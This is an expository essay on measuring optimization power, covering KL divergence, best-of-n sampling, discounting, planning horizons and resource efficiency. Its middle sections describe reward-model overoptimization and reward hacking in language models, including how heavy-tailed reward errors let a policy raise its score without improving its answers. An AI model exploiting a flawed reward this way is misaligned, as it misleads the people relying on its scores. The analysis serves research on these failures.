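In the earlier example, three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that is certain to yield 3 changes the baseline drastically, since two of the three outcomes no longer happen. But probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 also give an expected utility of 3, and no distribution closer to the baseline does as well. That distribution is 0.14 bits from the baseline. The action therefore scores 0.14 bits, because the rest of the change it makes doesn't raise expected utility.

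When an action does worse than the baseline, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give it a negative score whose size is the least change that would restore the lost expected utility. The even gamble between 0 and 4 scores −0.02 bits. Unlike averaged bits, this measure ranks the two options correctly.

Oddly, this measure gives an infinite score to a robot that always tidies a room, whether the room would have been tidy half the time without it or once in 4 million times. Swapping the two distributions in the formula would give the robot 1 bit in the first case and about 22 in the second, the same as on the improbability measure. That version seems closer to what people mean by a difficult result.

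### A rare prize

The order matters even more for events that almost never happen under the baseline. Suppose the only outcomes are a prize and no prize, and a policy raises the probability of the prize from a baseline of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1%.

| Measure | Score (bits) |
|---|---|
| Improbability of the prize itself | 100 |
| Improbability averaged over the policy's outcomes | 1 |
| D(q‖p), the order used in reinforcement learning | 0.92 |
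| D(p‖q), the order in Garrabrant's formula | 0.015 |

Under D(q‖p), the policy is as far from the baseline as a coin that lands heads 99% of the time is from a fair coin, but under D(p‖q), it is only about as far as a coin that lands heads 57% of the time.

D(p‖q) weights each outcome by its baseline probability, so the prize itself hardly counts, and almost all of the value comes from "no prize" becoming 1% less likely. If the baseline probability of the prize were 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, D(q‖p) would rise to 9.92 bits, but D(p‖q) would still be 0.015 bits. Garrabrant's measure is therefore almost zero even when a practically impossible outcome becomes 1% likely. This may be simple to fix, since the proposal doesn't depend on this particular notion of distance.

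### Closeness to a target

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) uses KL divergence to measure distance to a target, which optimization should reduce, rather than distance from a baseline. The target is the distribution that a code is designed for, and it makes outcomes with higher utility more likely. For example, if the code describes a world with a finished house in few bits and a world with piles of lumber in many, building the house shortens the description.

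The average description length equals the entropy of the outcomes plus their KL divergence from the target. For utilities 0, 3 and 4, the target probabilities are again 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25.

| Distribution of outcomes | Entropy (bits) | Divergence from target (bits) | Average description length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for certain | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| The target itself | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 |
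| 3 for certain | 0 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Even chance of 0 or 4 | 1 | 1.64 | 2.64 |

Closeness to the target isn't enough to rank these options. The sure 3 and the even gamble are equally far from it, and matching it exactly is worse than getting 4 for certain. Divergence determines the ranking only if every option has the same entropy. Wentworth shows how to make the entropies equal by describing the world in more detail. If an agent chooses whether a coin or a die determines the result, the description can include both the toss and the roll, which happen whichever one the agent chooses.

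*Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects that each bit saved is just one unit of utility gained, so counting bits saved doesn't measure optimization strength. That objection still applies, but it doesn't rule out basing theories of agency on information theory, which was Wentworth's stated hope.

### The best of 1,024 samples

One of the simplest ways to optimize is to draw n samples from the baseline and keep the best. Assume that no two samples tie, and let F be the share of the baseline that is worse than a given sample. According to *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), choosing the best of n multiplies that sample's probability density by n × Fⁿ⁻¹. With 1,024 samples, the very best results become 1,024 times as likely, while a middling one practically never survives. Averaging the natural logarithm of this factor over the chosen samples gives

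D(q‖p) = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

The result is in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm. One nat is 1.44 bits. For n = 1,024, the result is 5.93 nats, or 8.56 bits.

The improbability measure gives a higher number. For a single random sample, the share of the baseline at least as good is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and minus its natural logarithm averages 1 nat. For the best of n samples, the average is the nth harmonic number:

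expected improbability = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For n = 1,024 this is 7.51 nats, or 10.83 bits. Much of the 2.27-bit gap is luck, since a single random sample scores 1.44 bits on average even though it is drawn from the baseline itself.

The divergence is 1,466 bits with the baseline first, because the baseline constantly produces samples that best-of-1,024 would almost never select. For the rare prize, putting the baseline first made the divergence much smaller. No general rule converts the value in one order into the value in the other.

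Ties lower the divergence. If you toss a fair coin 1,024 times and keep the best result, it will almost always be heads, which is only 1 bit from the baseline. So when ties are possible, the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives this bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a better estimate, based on how likely the chosen answer was under the baseline.

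How much of the 8.56 bits is wasted depends on the utilities. A method called "tilting" achieves any given gain in expected utility with the smallest possible D(q‖p). It multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(β × utility) and rescales. If utility is a sample's rank, best-of-1,024 wastes almost nothing. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds a gap of at most 0.007 nats between tilting and a variant of best-of-n that draws a random number of samples. But if the utilities follow a bell curve, best-of-1,024 gains about 3.25 standard deviations on average, and tilting would gain as much with 7.6 bits.

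### Equal distances, different rewards

Developers of language models often optimize against a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, so pushing the scores it gives too high makes the answers worse, which is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then optimized against the smaller models, either by choosing the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself.

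With d as the square root of D(q‖p), two different curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Within a single method, distance from the baseline predicted results well. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000. Distance was less useful for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning had to move much further than best-of-n both to improve the answers and to make them worse. They concluded that KL divergence, the measure of distance, should not be used to compare amounts of optimization across methods. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small change in the right direction can matter a great deal. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal scores from the smaller reward model, though reinforcement learning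 still reached a higher peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same regularity within individual methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted the results from these methods.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied simulated robots that sample 256 plans, score them with a learned reward and favour those with high scores. Within each task, the true return again followed roughly one curve in d, even with two different rules for weighting the plans, but the curve's shape differed between tasks. Two walking robots first gained true return and then lost it as d grew. A robot arm opening a window gained at every distance tested, while the same arm opening a drawer, with a reward learned from 500 comparisons, lost from the start.

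Bakshi and Bose derive a formula for short distances that helps explain this:

gain ≈ ρ × σ × √(2 × D(q‖p))

The divergence is in nats, σ is the spread of true returns among the sampled plans, and ρ is the correlation between the learned score and the true return. At a divergence of 0.02 nats, a perfect score would gain 0.2σ. The learned score for one of the walking robots had a correlation of 0.66 and would gain 0.13σ. The drawer score agreed with 88% of the preference labels held back for testing, but its correlation was 0.07, so it would gain 0.014σ. The formula leaves out the loss from adding random noise to the plans, which was larger than this small gain.

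So the distance limits how much a system can gain, and the correlation determines how much of that it does gain. For utilities that follow a bell curve under the baseline, σ√(2K) is a strict limit at any distance K. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove this and add a second limit, which depends on the number of preference comparisons M:

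gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2rM)})

The share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question is r. If r is 1, 600 comparisons justify moving at most about 7.1 nats, and 300,000 comparisons about 13.3. Moving further than that can't raise the limit. In tests with language models, the best gain grew roughly with the square root of ln M, both for best-of-n and for tilting. For the smallest reward model, ln M itself fitted about as well.

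Distance from the baseline also can't show which systems are most exposed to a faulty score. Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a small move can concentrate probability on an exploit the baseline already produces occasionally, while a large move may shift probability to outputs where the score is accurate.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures "optimization pressure" by the weight an agent puts on reward relative to KL divergence, rather than by how far the agent moves. In its model, some imperfect reward always leads to an improvement if the pressure is low enough. But doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the pressure, so the number means little without a fixed unit of reward.

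### Errors with heavy tails

The limit σ√(2K) depends on the bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that no such limit exists for heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much less rare than under a bell curve.

Suppose a reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the baseline, so errors above a million have a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises that probability to 1 in 10,000 adds about 100 or more to the average reward while moving only 0.0025 bits from the baseline. A policy can get the same gain from errors above a billion by raising their probability to 1 in 10 million, which moves it only about 0.0000035 bits. If the error instead follows a bell curve, raising its average by 100 standard deviations takes at least 7,213 bits.

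The average reward can therefore grow without limit while the distance shrinks toward zero and the answers become no better than before. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, true quality instead rises without limit as developers relax the penalty on distance. Kwa and colleagues found the same difference between heavy and light tails when they replaced the penalty with a rule that accepts any answer above a threshold, though this result needs slightly stronger assumptions. The problem therefore isn't specific to KL divergence.

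Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the results mostly suggested that the rewards were light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models would score unusually highly. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats, or about 19 bits, from the baseline, but its average reward would rise by only 0.026. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

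## How do speed, planning horizon and discounting change the ranking?

Most of the measures so far don't depend on how long a result took. When people include time, they may mean how soon a result comes, how far ahead a system looks when it chooses, how much less later results count, or how long a result lasts. A system can be high on one of these and low on another.

| System | Result takes | Looks ahead | Result lasts |
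|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a steep valley | Seconds | Not at all | Indefinitely |
| Child building a sandcastle | An hour | An hour | Until the tide comes in |
| Sprinter training for one race | Four years | Four years | Ten seconds |

Discounting isn't in the table because it is part of a goal, or of the way someone scores results, and it doesn't have to match how far a system looks ahead. A chess program may search 40 moves ahead for a goal that values each win 10% less for every move it takes. A win on the 40th move then counts for about 1.5% of an immediate one. Conversely, someone may care as much about the next century as about today and be unable to predict anything beyond next week. (The "time horizons" that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes are different again, since they express the difficulty of a task as the time it takes a skilled person.)

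A state can also last without the system robustly converging to it. Billiard balls at rest stay where they are if nobody touches the table, but they don't return to their positions after a nudge.

### Bits per unit time

Altair's second *Draft* proposes reserving "optimization power" for bits of optimization per unit time, by analogy with physics, where power is energy per unit time. Writers since Yudkowsky have often used the term for the bits themselves. Moving the ball on the eight-slot wheel from slot 4 to slot 7 gains 2 bits. A player who does it in 2 seconds has a power of 1 bit per second, and one who takes 20 seconds has a power of 0.1 bits per second.

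Dividing optimization by the time taken easily reverses a ranking. A system that gains 10 bits in 100 seconds has optimized more than one that gains 4 bits in 10 seconds, but it has only a quarter of the power, in bits per second.

The rate may also change during a run. A program that does best-of-n sampling and draws one sample per second has an average score of 1.44 bits after one second, 4.88 bits after 16 seconds and 10.83 bits after 1,024 seconds. Its average rate therefore falls from 1.44 to 0.30 to 0.011 bits per second. A second program that starts at 0 and gains a steady 0.05 bits per second is behind the first for more than two and a half minutes and ahead from then on. Which program is more powerful depends on the time span, so a figure for power needs to come with the time span it covers.

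### Three trajectories and a cut-off date

Altair therefore suggests looking at the whole curve of optimization over time, and sketches three shapes. The first rises exponentially, which he considers extremely common. The second falls for a while before rising past the exponential curve. The third stays unimpressive for a long time and then shoots up. He gives no figures, but the following scores, in bits, show these shapes for three systems that all start at 4 bits.

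| System | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 6 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Loss, then larger gain | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| Late jump | 4 | 4 | 30 |

Each system ranks first at one of the three dates. The system that later recovers has negative power at step 10 because it has lost 2 bits by then.

Altair thinks a loss followed by a larger gain could indicate that the system contains an agent, because agents deliberately accept worse states to reach better ones later. The late jump could come from a similar strategy, in which an agent spends a long time learning and acquiring resources and then uses them to reach its goal as fast as it can. But a curve alone is weak evidence of such a strategy. A ball that rolls fast enough can climb out of a shallow crater and drop into a deeper one next to it. If we rank positions by depth, this is also a loss followed by a larger gain. To test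 whether a system accepts a loss for the sake of a later gain, one would have to remove the gain and see whether the system still accepts the loss, as in the causal tests of aim.

The exponential curve can't be as general as Altair suspects. The random sampler gains less with each additional second. If there are finitely many outcomes and each has a nonzero probability, the best outcome also sets a ceiling. With 1,024 equally likely outcomes, no curve can rise above 10 bits.

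*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* treats the cut-off date as a free parameter and finds no natural way to choose it in general. If a task has a last step, one can score the state at that step. If a system roughly converges, one can score it when it has converged, but somebody has to decide what counts as converged. Requiring every state to be at least as good as the one before removes the need for a date but disqualifies any system that accepts a temporary loss, even one that later more than makes up for it.

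Another option is to score the whole run. An ordering of states isn't enough to compute an average, but it is enough to pick out the best, worst or median state. Suppose one agent reaches the best of 1,024 states for one step and spends the other nine steps at rank 900, while another stays at rank 50 for all ten. The first agent does better when judged by its best state, but worse when judged by its median or worst state. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* notes that the choice of quantile in effect sets a trade-off between reaching a peak once and keeping a result from degrading.

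If we measure in bits instead of ranks, we can also add up the scores and give later ones less weight. If all three dates in the table count equally, the late jump comes first with 38 bits, ahead of the temporary loss with 32 and steady growth with 28.5. If each date counts half as much as the one before, steady growth comes first with 13.9 bits, followed by the late jump with 13.5 and the temporary loss with 12.5.

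Altair would not add up results over time. In a comment reproduced in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, he says that the earlier states no longer matter once we know how good the later one is. If an agent cares that something happened, its memory of the event is part of the later state and can affect how that state ranks. He grants that this works less well when the analyst ranks only the agent's environment, which doesn't contain its memory. Adding a running total to the description of the state would make the final state reflect earlier results, but ranking final states would then amount to ranking trajectories, and someone would still have to decide how the total weighs early results against late ones.

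### A reversal under discounting

People usually weigh payments that arrive at different times with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A payment one step later counts γ times as much as an immediate one, a payment two steps later γ² times as much, and so on.

Compare two policies. Early pays 1 per step from step 1 onward, while Late pays nothing for ten steps and then 3 per step from step 11. Their discounted totals are

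Early = 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

Late = 3 × γ¹⁰ ÷ (1 − γ)

Late is better if 3 × γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, which means that γ has to exceed about 0.896.

| Discount factor | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| 0.90 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| 0.95 | 20.0 | 35.9 |

The policies are the same in every row. If a cut-off date replaces discounting, Early is ahead for cut-offs before step 15, the two tie at step 15 with a total of 15 each, and Late is ahead from step 16.

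The threshold depends on the delay and on the size of the reward. If Late's payments began 100 steps after Early's, γ would have to exceed 0.989. If they began after ten steps but were a million each, a γ of 0.252 would be enough, so even a very impatient agent would wait if the payments were large enough. We therefore can't infer how much an agent discounts from how long it waits alone.

People often translate a discount factor into an effective horizon:

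effective horizon = 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of γ, the effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. If a process has a 10% chance of ending after each step, it lasts 10 steps on average, so an agent that expects to be switched off at this rate would discount by 0.9 even if it didn't mind waiting.

Payments beyond the effective horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, about 35% of the total weight falls on steps after the tenth, which is why Late narrowly wins. A planner that replaced this discount factor with a hard limit of 10 steps would count none of Late's payments and would choose Early.

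### When the ranking settles

In the example, the ranking stops changing once γ is above 0.896. In the 1960s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a similar result for Markov decision processes, a large class of problems in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. If the numbers of states and actions are finite, some fixed rule with one action for each state is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1 (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*). Such a rule is called Blackwell optimal.

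The ranking of fixed rules stops changing once the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. Each rule's discounted total is one polynomial in γ divided by another, so the totals of any two rules are either always equal or equal at only finitely many values of γ. There are also finitely many rules, so there is a last value of γ below 1 at which any two of them change places.

The ranking may reverse several times before that point. Suppose one plan gives a reward of 4 at step 1 and 10 at step 3, while another gives 13 at step 2. Discounted to step 1, the first plan's value minus the second's is 4 − 13γ + 10γ², which is zero at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8. The first plan is better when γ is below 0.5 or above 0.8, and the second is better in between. The most and least patient agents therefore choose the same plan, so two agents making the same choice doesn't show that they discount alike.

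*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) introduces the term "Blackwell discount factor" for the value above which the set of optimal rules no longer changes, and proves that it exists in every finite Markov decision process. If Early and Late are the only options, it is about 0.896. Anyone who knows this value can find a Blackwell-optimal rule by solving an ordinary discounted problem with a higher discount factor.

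Such a rule also has the best long-run average, as *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) explains. But the reverse doesn't hold. A rule that receives no reward for a thousand steps and then 3 per step forever has the same long-run average as one that receives 3 per step from the start, but its discounted total is lower for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

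Blackwell's conditions matter, as the following example shows. Suppose a wine is worth n/(n + 1) after n years in the cellar, so each further year improves it a little. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per year, the best time to drink it is after 3 years. With γ = 0.999 it is after 31 years, and with γ = 0.99999 it is after 316. The wine can have infinitely many ages, and no single waiting time is best for all discount factors near 1. Without discounting, waiting another year is always better than drinking the wine now, so always choosing the better option means never drinking it.

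Rosenberg and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for an agent that sees only part of the state. For any positive shortfall, however small, a single strategy stays within that shortfall of the optimum at every discount factor close enough to 1.

Blackwell optimality ranks optimizers without an arbitrary choice of discount factor, but the ranking applies only to people who care almost equally about every future step. It may also settle only when γ is extremely close to 1. If Late's payments began after a million steps, γ would have to exceed 0.9999989 for Late to rank above Early, which is an effective horizon of about 910,000 steps. Anyone who needs a result next year would be right to prefer Early.

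### Planning less far ahead and doing better

If a system has a perfect model of the world and enough time to calculate, looking further ahead can't make its choices worse. The usual reason to look less far ahead is to save computation. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, studies how much reward a system with an accurate model loses by doing so, and identifies features of the rewards and of the way states change that limit the loss.

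Real systems usually have to estimate their model from experience. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that planning less far ahead can then give better results, even with unlimited computation. They distinguish the evaluation discount factor, which is part of the task and determines how good a policy is, from the planning discount factor, which is a setting the planner uses to choose a policy.

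The explanation is overfitting, in which a method with too many options picks one that fits chance features of its data. A planner chooses the policy that looks best in its estimated model, and some policies look best only because of lucky observations. If it considers only the next reward, the rewards alone determine its policy, and errors about which states follow which actions can't affect its choice. The further ahead it looks, the more policies could be optimal in some possible model. Jiang and colleagues prove that this set of policies never shrinks as the planning discount factor rises. With 10 states and 2 actions, the set starts as a single policy if no state has a tie for the best immediate reward, and it grows to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies unless every state offers the same best reward.

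They also derive an upper limit on the loss from planning with a model that has the right rewards but estimated transitions. The limit is the sum of two parts:

loss from looking less far = largest reward × (evaluation horizon − planning horizon)

loss from a wrong model = largest reward × 2 × (planning horizon)² × √(ln(2 × states × actions × policies ÷ δ) ÷ (2n))

The horizons are effective horizons, n is the number of observations of each action in each state, "policies" is the number of policies in the set just described, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. A longer planning horizon reduces the loss from not looking far enough ahead but increases the loss from errors in the model. More data reduces only the loss from model errors, so the best planning horizon should grow with the amount of data.

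The limit is too loose to use for choosing a planning horizon. With 20 observations, 10 states, 2 actions, a planning horizon of 10 and an evaluation horizon of 100, the limit at 95% confidence is more than 170 times the largest reward, although no policy can lose more than 100 times that reward.

The simulations are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, all with an evaluation discount factor of 0.99. For each problem, they created 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 records of ten random steps each, and tried planning discount factors from 0 to 0.99. The best planning factor rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed at or below about 0.65. A factor of 0.65 gives an effective horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 steps for the evaluation factor. Relative to other planning factors, 0.99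 did badly with little data and 0.3 did badly with a lot. Choosing the factor by testing candidates on data held back from the estimate did nearly as well as the best fixed factor at every data size.

These problems probably favour short plans. Each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so the effects of a choice tend to fade quickly. A planner with a discount factor of 0.65 would value Late at only 4% of Early, so it would choose Early and lose most of the available reward.

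The same effect appeared when Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a search method that simulates a limited number of possible futures, on a benchmark in which a robot looks for valuable rocks. An intermediate search depth always gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000. The simulator was accurate, but UCT used only a sample of its predictions.

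A long planning horizon is therefore not an achievement in the way that extra bits are. If two systems have equally long-term goals, the one that plans less far ahead may serve them better because it knows less and plans accordingly. A profile that includes a system's horizon should state separately how far ahead the system plans and how far in the future its results occur.

### A solver without a trajectory

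Curves, rates and cut-off dates all assume that optimization happens step by step. A reader of Flint's essay on robust convergence objects that a program can also minimize a function by finding a formula for the function's slope and solving for the point where the slope is zero. For (x − 3)², the slope is 2(x − 3), so the answer is 3. The program never improves on an earlier estimate, but it seems odd to deny that it optimizes.

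In reply to the general complaint that his definition requires time, Flint asks why that is a problem, and whether the concern is just that one can't tell from a single moment whether a system is optimizing. The reader answers that an optimization problem is usually stated as finding the x with the highest f(x), with no mention of time, so it would be surprising if a definition had to mention it. The reader adds that a program could test many options in parallel and pick the best one. Another participant suggests using "maximizer" for a system that finds the highest value by whatever method, and "optimizer" for one that starts from some state and finds a better one, even if it gets stuck before reaching the best.

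Running the program also takes the computer from one physical state to another, which seems to count as a trajectory even if no estimate improves along it. But the program is still less robust than the one that finds the square root of two by moving downhill. If somebody changes 2(x − 3) to 2(x − 5) during the calculation, the answer will be 5, and nothing will correct it.

The improbability measure gives both kinds of program the same score for the same answer. Bits per unit time can also be used for both, as long as the time measured covers the whole run. But if the analyst scores only the program's current answer, the formula-solving program's score stays flat and then rises suddenly. This looks much like Altair's late jump, although the program wasn't acquiring resources or waiting for the right moment.

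## Should the score depend on what the result cost?

Suppose a catalogue lists 2²⁰ screws, about a million, each slightly longer than the last, and only one fits a particular hole. Someone who looks up entries at random needs 2²⁰ tries on average to find it. Someone who knows the list is in order can try the middle screw, discard the half that must be too long or too short, and repeat. This method, called bisection, takes about 20 steps. If the baseline makes every screw equally likely, both searches score 20 bits.

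Bits per unit time would separate the two, but a search also uses computation, energy, data and knowledge that somebody gathered beforehand.

### Exhaustive search and deadlines

Exhaustive search tries every option and keeps the best, so with enough time it always gets the highest possible score. Yampolskiy (2011) calls brute force the simplest way to get exact answers to the hardest computational problems, but extremely inefficient. Commenting on Stuart Armstrong's post *How to measure optimisation power*, Tim Tyler objects that a measure of "power" shouldn't give full marks to a "brain-dead algorithm". Shane Legg, who co-wrote *Agents and Devices*, had raised the same problem.

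Armstrong replies that the measure already accounts indirectly for the resources a system uses, because it scores only what the system achieves. Suppose somebody will smash an AI in a year unless it produces something. If the AI relies on an exhaustive search that would take longer than a year, it scores zero. Rivals who try to derail a slow search can lower the score in much the same way.

The catalogue shows when this reply works. Suppose a computer checks 1,000 entries per second and must stop after a minute. Bisection finishes in a fiftieth of a second and scores 20 bits. Random draws have a 5.6% chance of finding the right screw, so they average 1.1 bits if no other screw is any use. But if the screws are ranked by how nearly they fit, random draws average about 16.5 bits. The deadline allows 6% of the tries they would normally need but lowers their score by only 3.5 bits, because doubling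 the number of tries adds about one bit. With a day instead of a minute, both methods score 20 bits again.

So the reply works if the limit is tight enough to make the wasteful method fail, and if failing makes a large difference to the ranking. Somebody also has to choose the limit, and Tyler points out that ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it get different scores. Armstrong accepts this, since he thinks a score belongs to a particular system, including its hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm. On a computer a thousand times faster, random draws would almost certainly find the right screw within the minute. Armstrong's version is useful for predicting what a machine will achieve, but not very useful for judging how good the machine's method is.

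A deadline also doesn't help when two systems succeed at different tasks. Another participant in the discussion compares subtraction with finding values that make a complicated logical formula true, a problem for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. If we choose the two tasks so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either, a program that only subtracts gets the same score as one that can solve any such formula.

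A reader of Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gives a case in which the easier task scores higher. Only two strings of ten million bits repeat the same bit throughout, so printing one of them scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings of that length would play as a pleasant song, so composing one scores less. Yudkowsky replies that the first task seems easy because a short program for it comes to mind at once. For someone who could only submit guesses and be told "right" or "wrong", the first task would be harder than the song. He prefers to treat ease as a separate question about how hard it is to find an algorithm that searches the space well.

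### Dividing by resources

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means getting strong results from few resources in many kinds of task, so bits of optimization alone don't measure it. The economist Robin Hanson commented that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. Dividing the amount of optimization by the resources used is meant to remove this advantage. It also lowers the score of natural selection, which has produced remarkable organisms but took 3.85 billion years. Yudkowsky expects that human engineers with that much time and as many experiments would have made far better designs.

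Hanson objected that simply dividing the score by resources makes little sense, and Yudkowsky conceded that the method is "very naive". He compared a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion elementary calculations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion, but he suspected that the second is much better designed.

He is probably right, as a comparison with random guessing shows. If each calculation could check one guess, guessing would take about 1.1 trillion calculations to reach 40 bits, so the first mind might be doing no better than chance. Reaching 80 bits would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, 600 billion times as many as the second mind used.

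Dividing can also reward giving up early. If the screws rank by how nearly they fit, a single random draw averages 1.44 bits for one try. Bisection gets 20 bits in 20 steps, or 1 bit per step, so it has the lower ratio even though it finds the right screw. Subtracting on a logarithmic scale works better here:

bits beyond guessing = bits achieved − log₂(number of tries)

Bisection then scores 15.7 bits, the single draw 1.44 and a full random search about zero. Yudkowsky's two minds score 0.1 and 39.1. But this formula still accounts for only one resource, and it assumes that each guess uses one unit of it.

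### Which resource goes in the denominator?

Suppose a laptop running at 50 watts makes its million random draws in a tenth of a second. A person whose brain uses 20 watts does the bisection, taking five seconds per step. Both score 20 bits, but the laptop uses 5 joules and the person uses 2,000.

| Resource | Laptop, random draws | Person, bisection |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons during the search | 0.00002 bits each | 1 bit each |
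| Energy | 4 bits per joule | 0.01 bits per joule |
| Comparisons, including sorting the catalogue | 0.00002 bits each | 0.000001 bits each |

The person is more efficient by the first measure and the laptop by the other two. The last row includes the roughly 20 million comparisons needed to sort the catalogue, which random search doesn't need. Sorting saves work overall if people use the same catalogue for more than about twenty searches, so the efficiency of bisection depends on how many searches follow the sorting. Yudkowsky notes something similar about the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers did their work once, while the machine had to search afresh in every game.

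Economists would combine different resources using market prices. Yudkowsky objects that somebody has to set those prices and may set them badly. We also can't use them to measure how intelligent a whole economy is, because the prices are among the things that economy has worked out. Inferring the resources' values from a system's own choices has a similar problem. If a mind would give up two units of processing power for one unit of memory, memory may really be twice as valuable, or the mind may be bad at using its processor.

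Hanson instead recommends a production function, which gives a system's output for every combination of inputs. For the catalogue, this would be a curve of bits against steps. After ten steps, bisection has narrowed the search to 1,024 neighbouring screws, which guarantees about 10 bits, while ten random draws average 4.2. A reader complained that we don't know how either of Yudkowsky's two minds would do with the other's resources, and such a curve would show this. A production function seems the best of these options for comparing methods, although it isn't a single score and two methods' curves can cross. Yudkowsky concludes that he may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

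Another reader doubts that efficiency matters at all for an agent's ultimate goal. A resource is something the agent could use for another goal. If the ranking of outcomes covers everything the agent cares about, it already reflects what the agent gave up, and subtracting the resources used would count them twice. But most rankings cover only one task, such as finding a screw, and leave out what else the electricity could have been used for.

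### How much can one bit of observation achieve?

If the resource is information, random search and bisection use the same amount. Both end with someone knowing which of 2²⁰ screws fits, which is 20 bits. Bisection gains about one bit per step, whereas a failed random draw rules out only one screw.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit on what a controller can do with information. A controller is a device that acts on a system, as a thermostat acts on a room. They measure its success by how much entropy, or uncertainty about the system's state, it removes:

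entropy removed after observing ≤ most entropy removable without observing + information gained

The information gained is the entropy of the system before the observation minus its average entropy afterwards. The "most removable without observing" is the largest reduction in entropy that any available action could achieve from any initial distribution of states.

Their later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, contains a simple proof. Call the initial state X, the controller's reading C and the final state X′, and let H stand for entropy. Once the controller has its reading, the remaining uncertainty is H(X|C) on average. It then performs one fixed action, just as a controller without a sensor would, so it can remove at most the amount that is removable without observing, which we can call R:

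H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − R

Somebody who doesn't know the reading can't be less uncertain about the final state, on average, than somebody who does. Therefore H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C), and

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + R

The left side is the entropy removed, and H(X) − H(X|C) is the information gained.

For example, suppose a switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and a controller can flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't remove any entropy, because flipping the switch leaves both positions equally likely. If the controller looks first and flips the switch only when it is at 1, the switch always ends at 0. The controller has then gained one bit of information and removed one bit of entropy, which is the most the limit allows.

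If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it supplies only 0.53 bits. In 10% of cases the switch ends at 1, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits, which is again the limit. But if the switch starts at 0 with 80% probability, the same sensor supplies 0.36 bits and the controller removes only 0.25 bits. Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as the extra entropy it removes by observing, divided by the information it gained. The efficiency here is 71%.

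The limit depends on what the controller can do. If it had a button that set the switch to 0 from either position, it could remove the full bit without looking. The limit also applies only to a single step. According to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), the version for several steps is very weak, because a controller's current action may also depend on earlier measurements.

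A controller can remove entropy without reaching a preferred state. Suppose, as Yudkowsky does, that the switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. A controller that always sets it to "destroyed" removes one bit of entropy, just like one that always sets it to "saved". But on the improbability measure, the first scores 0 bits and the second scores 1 bit.

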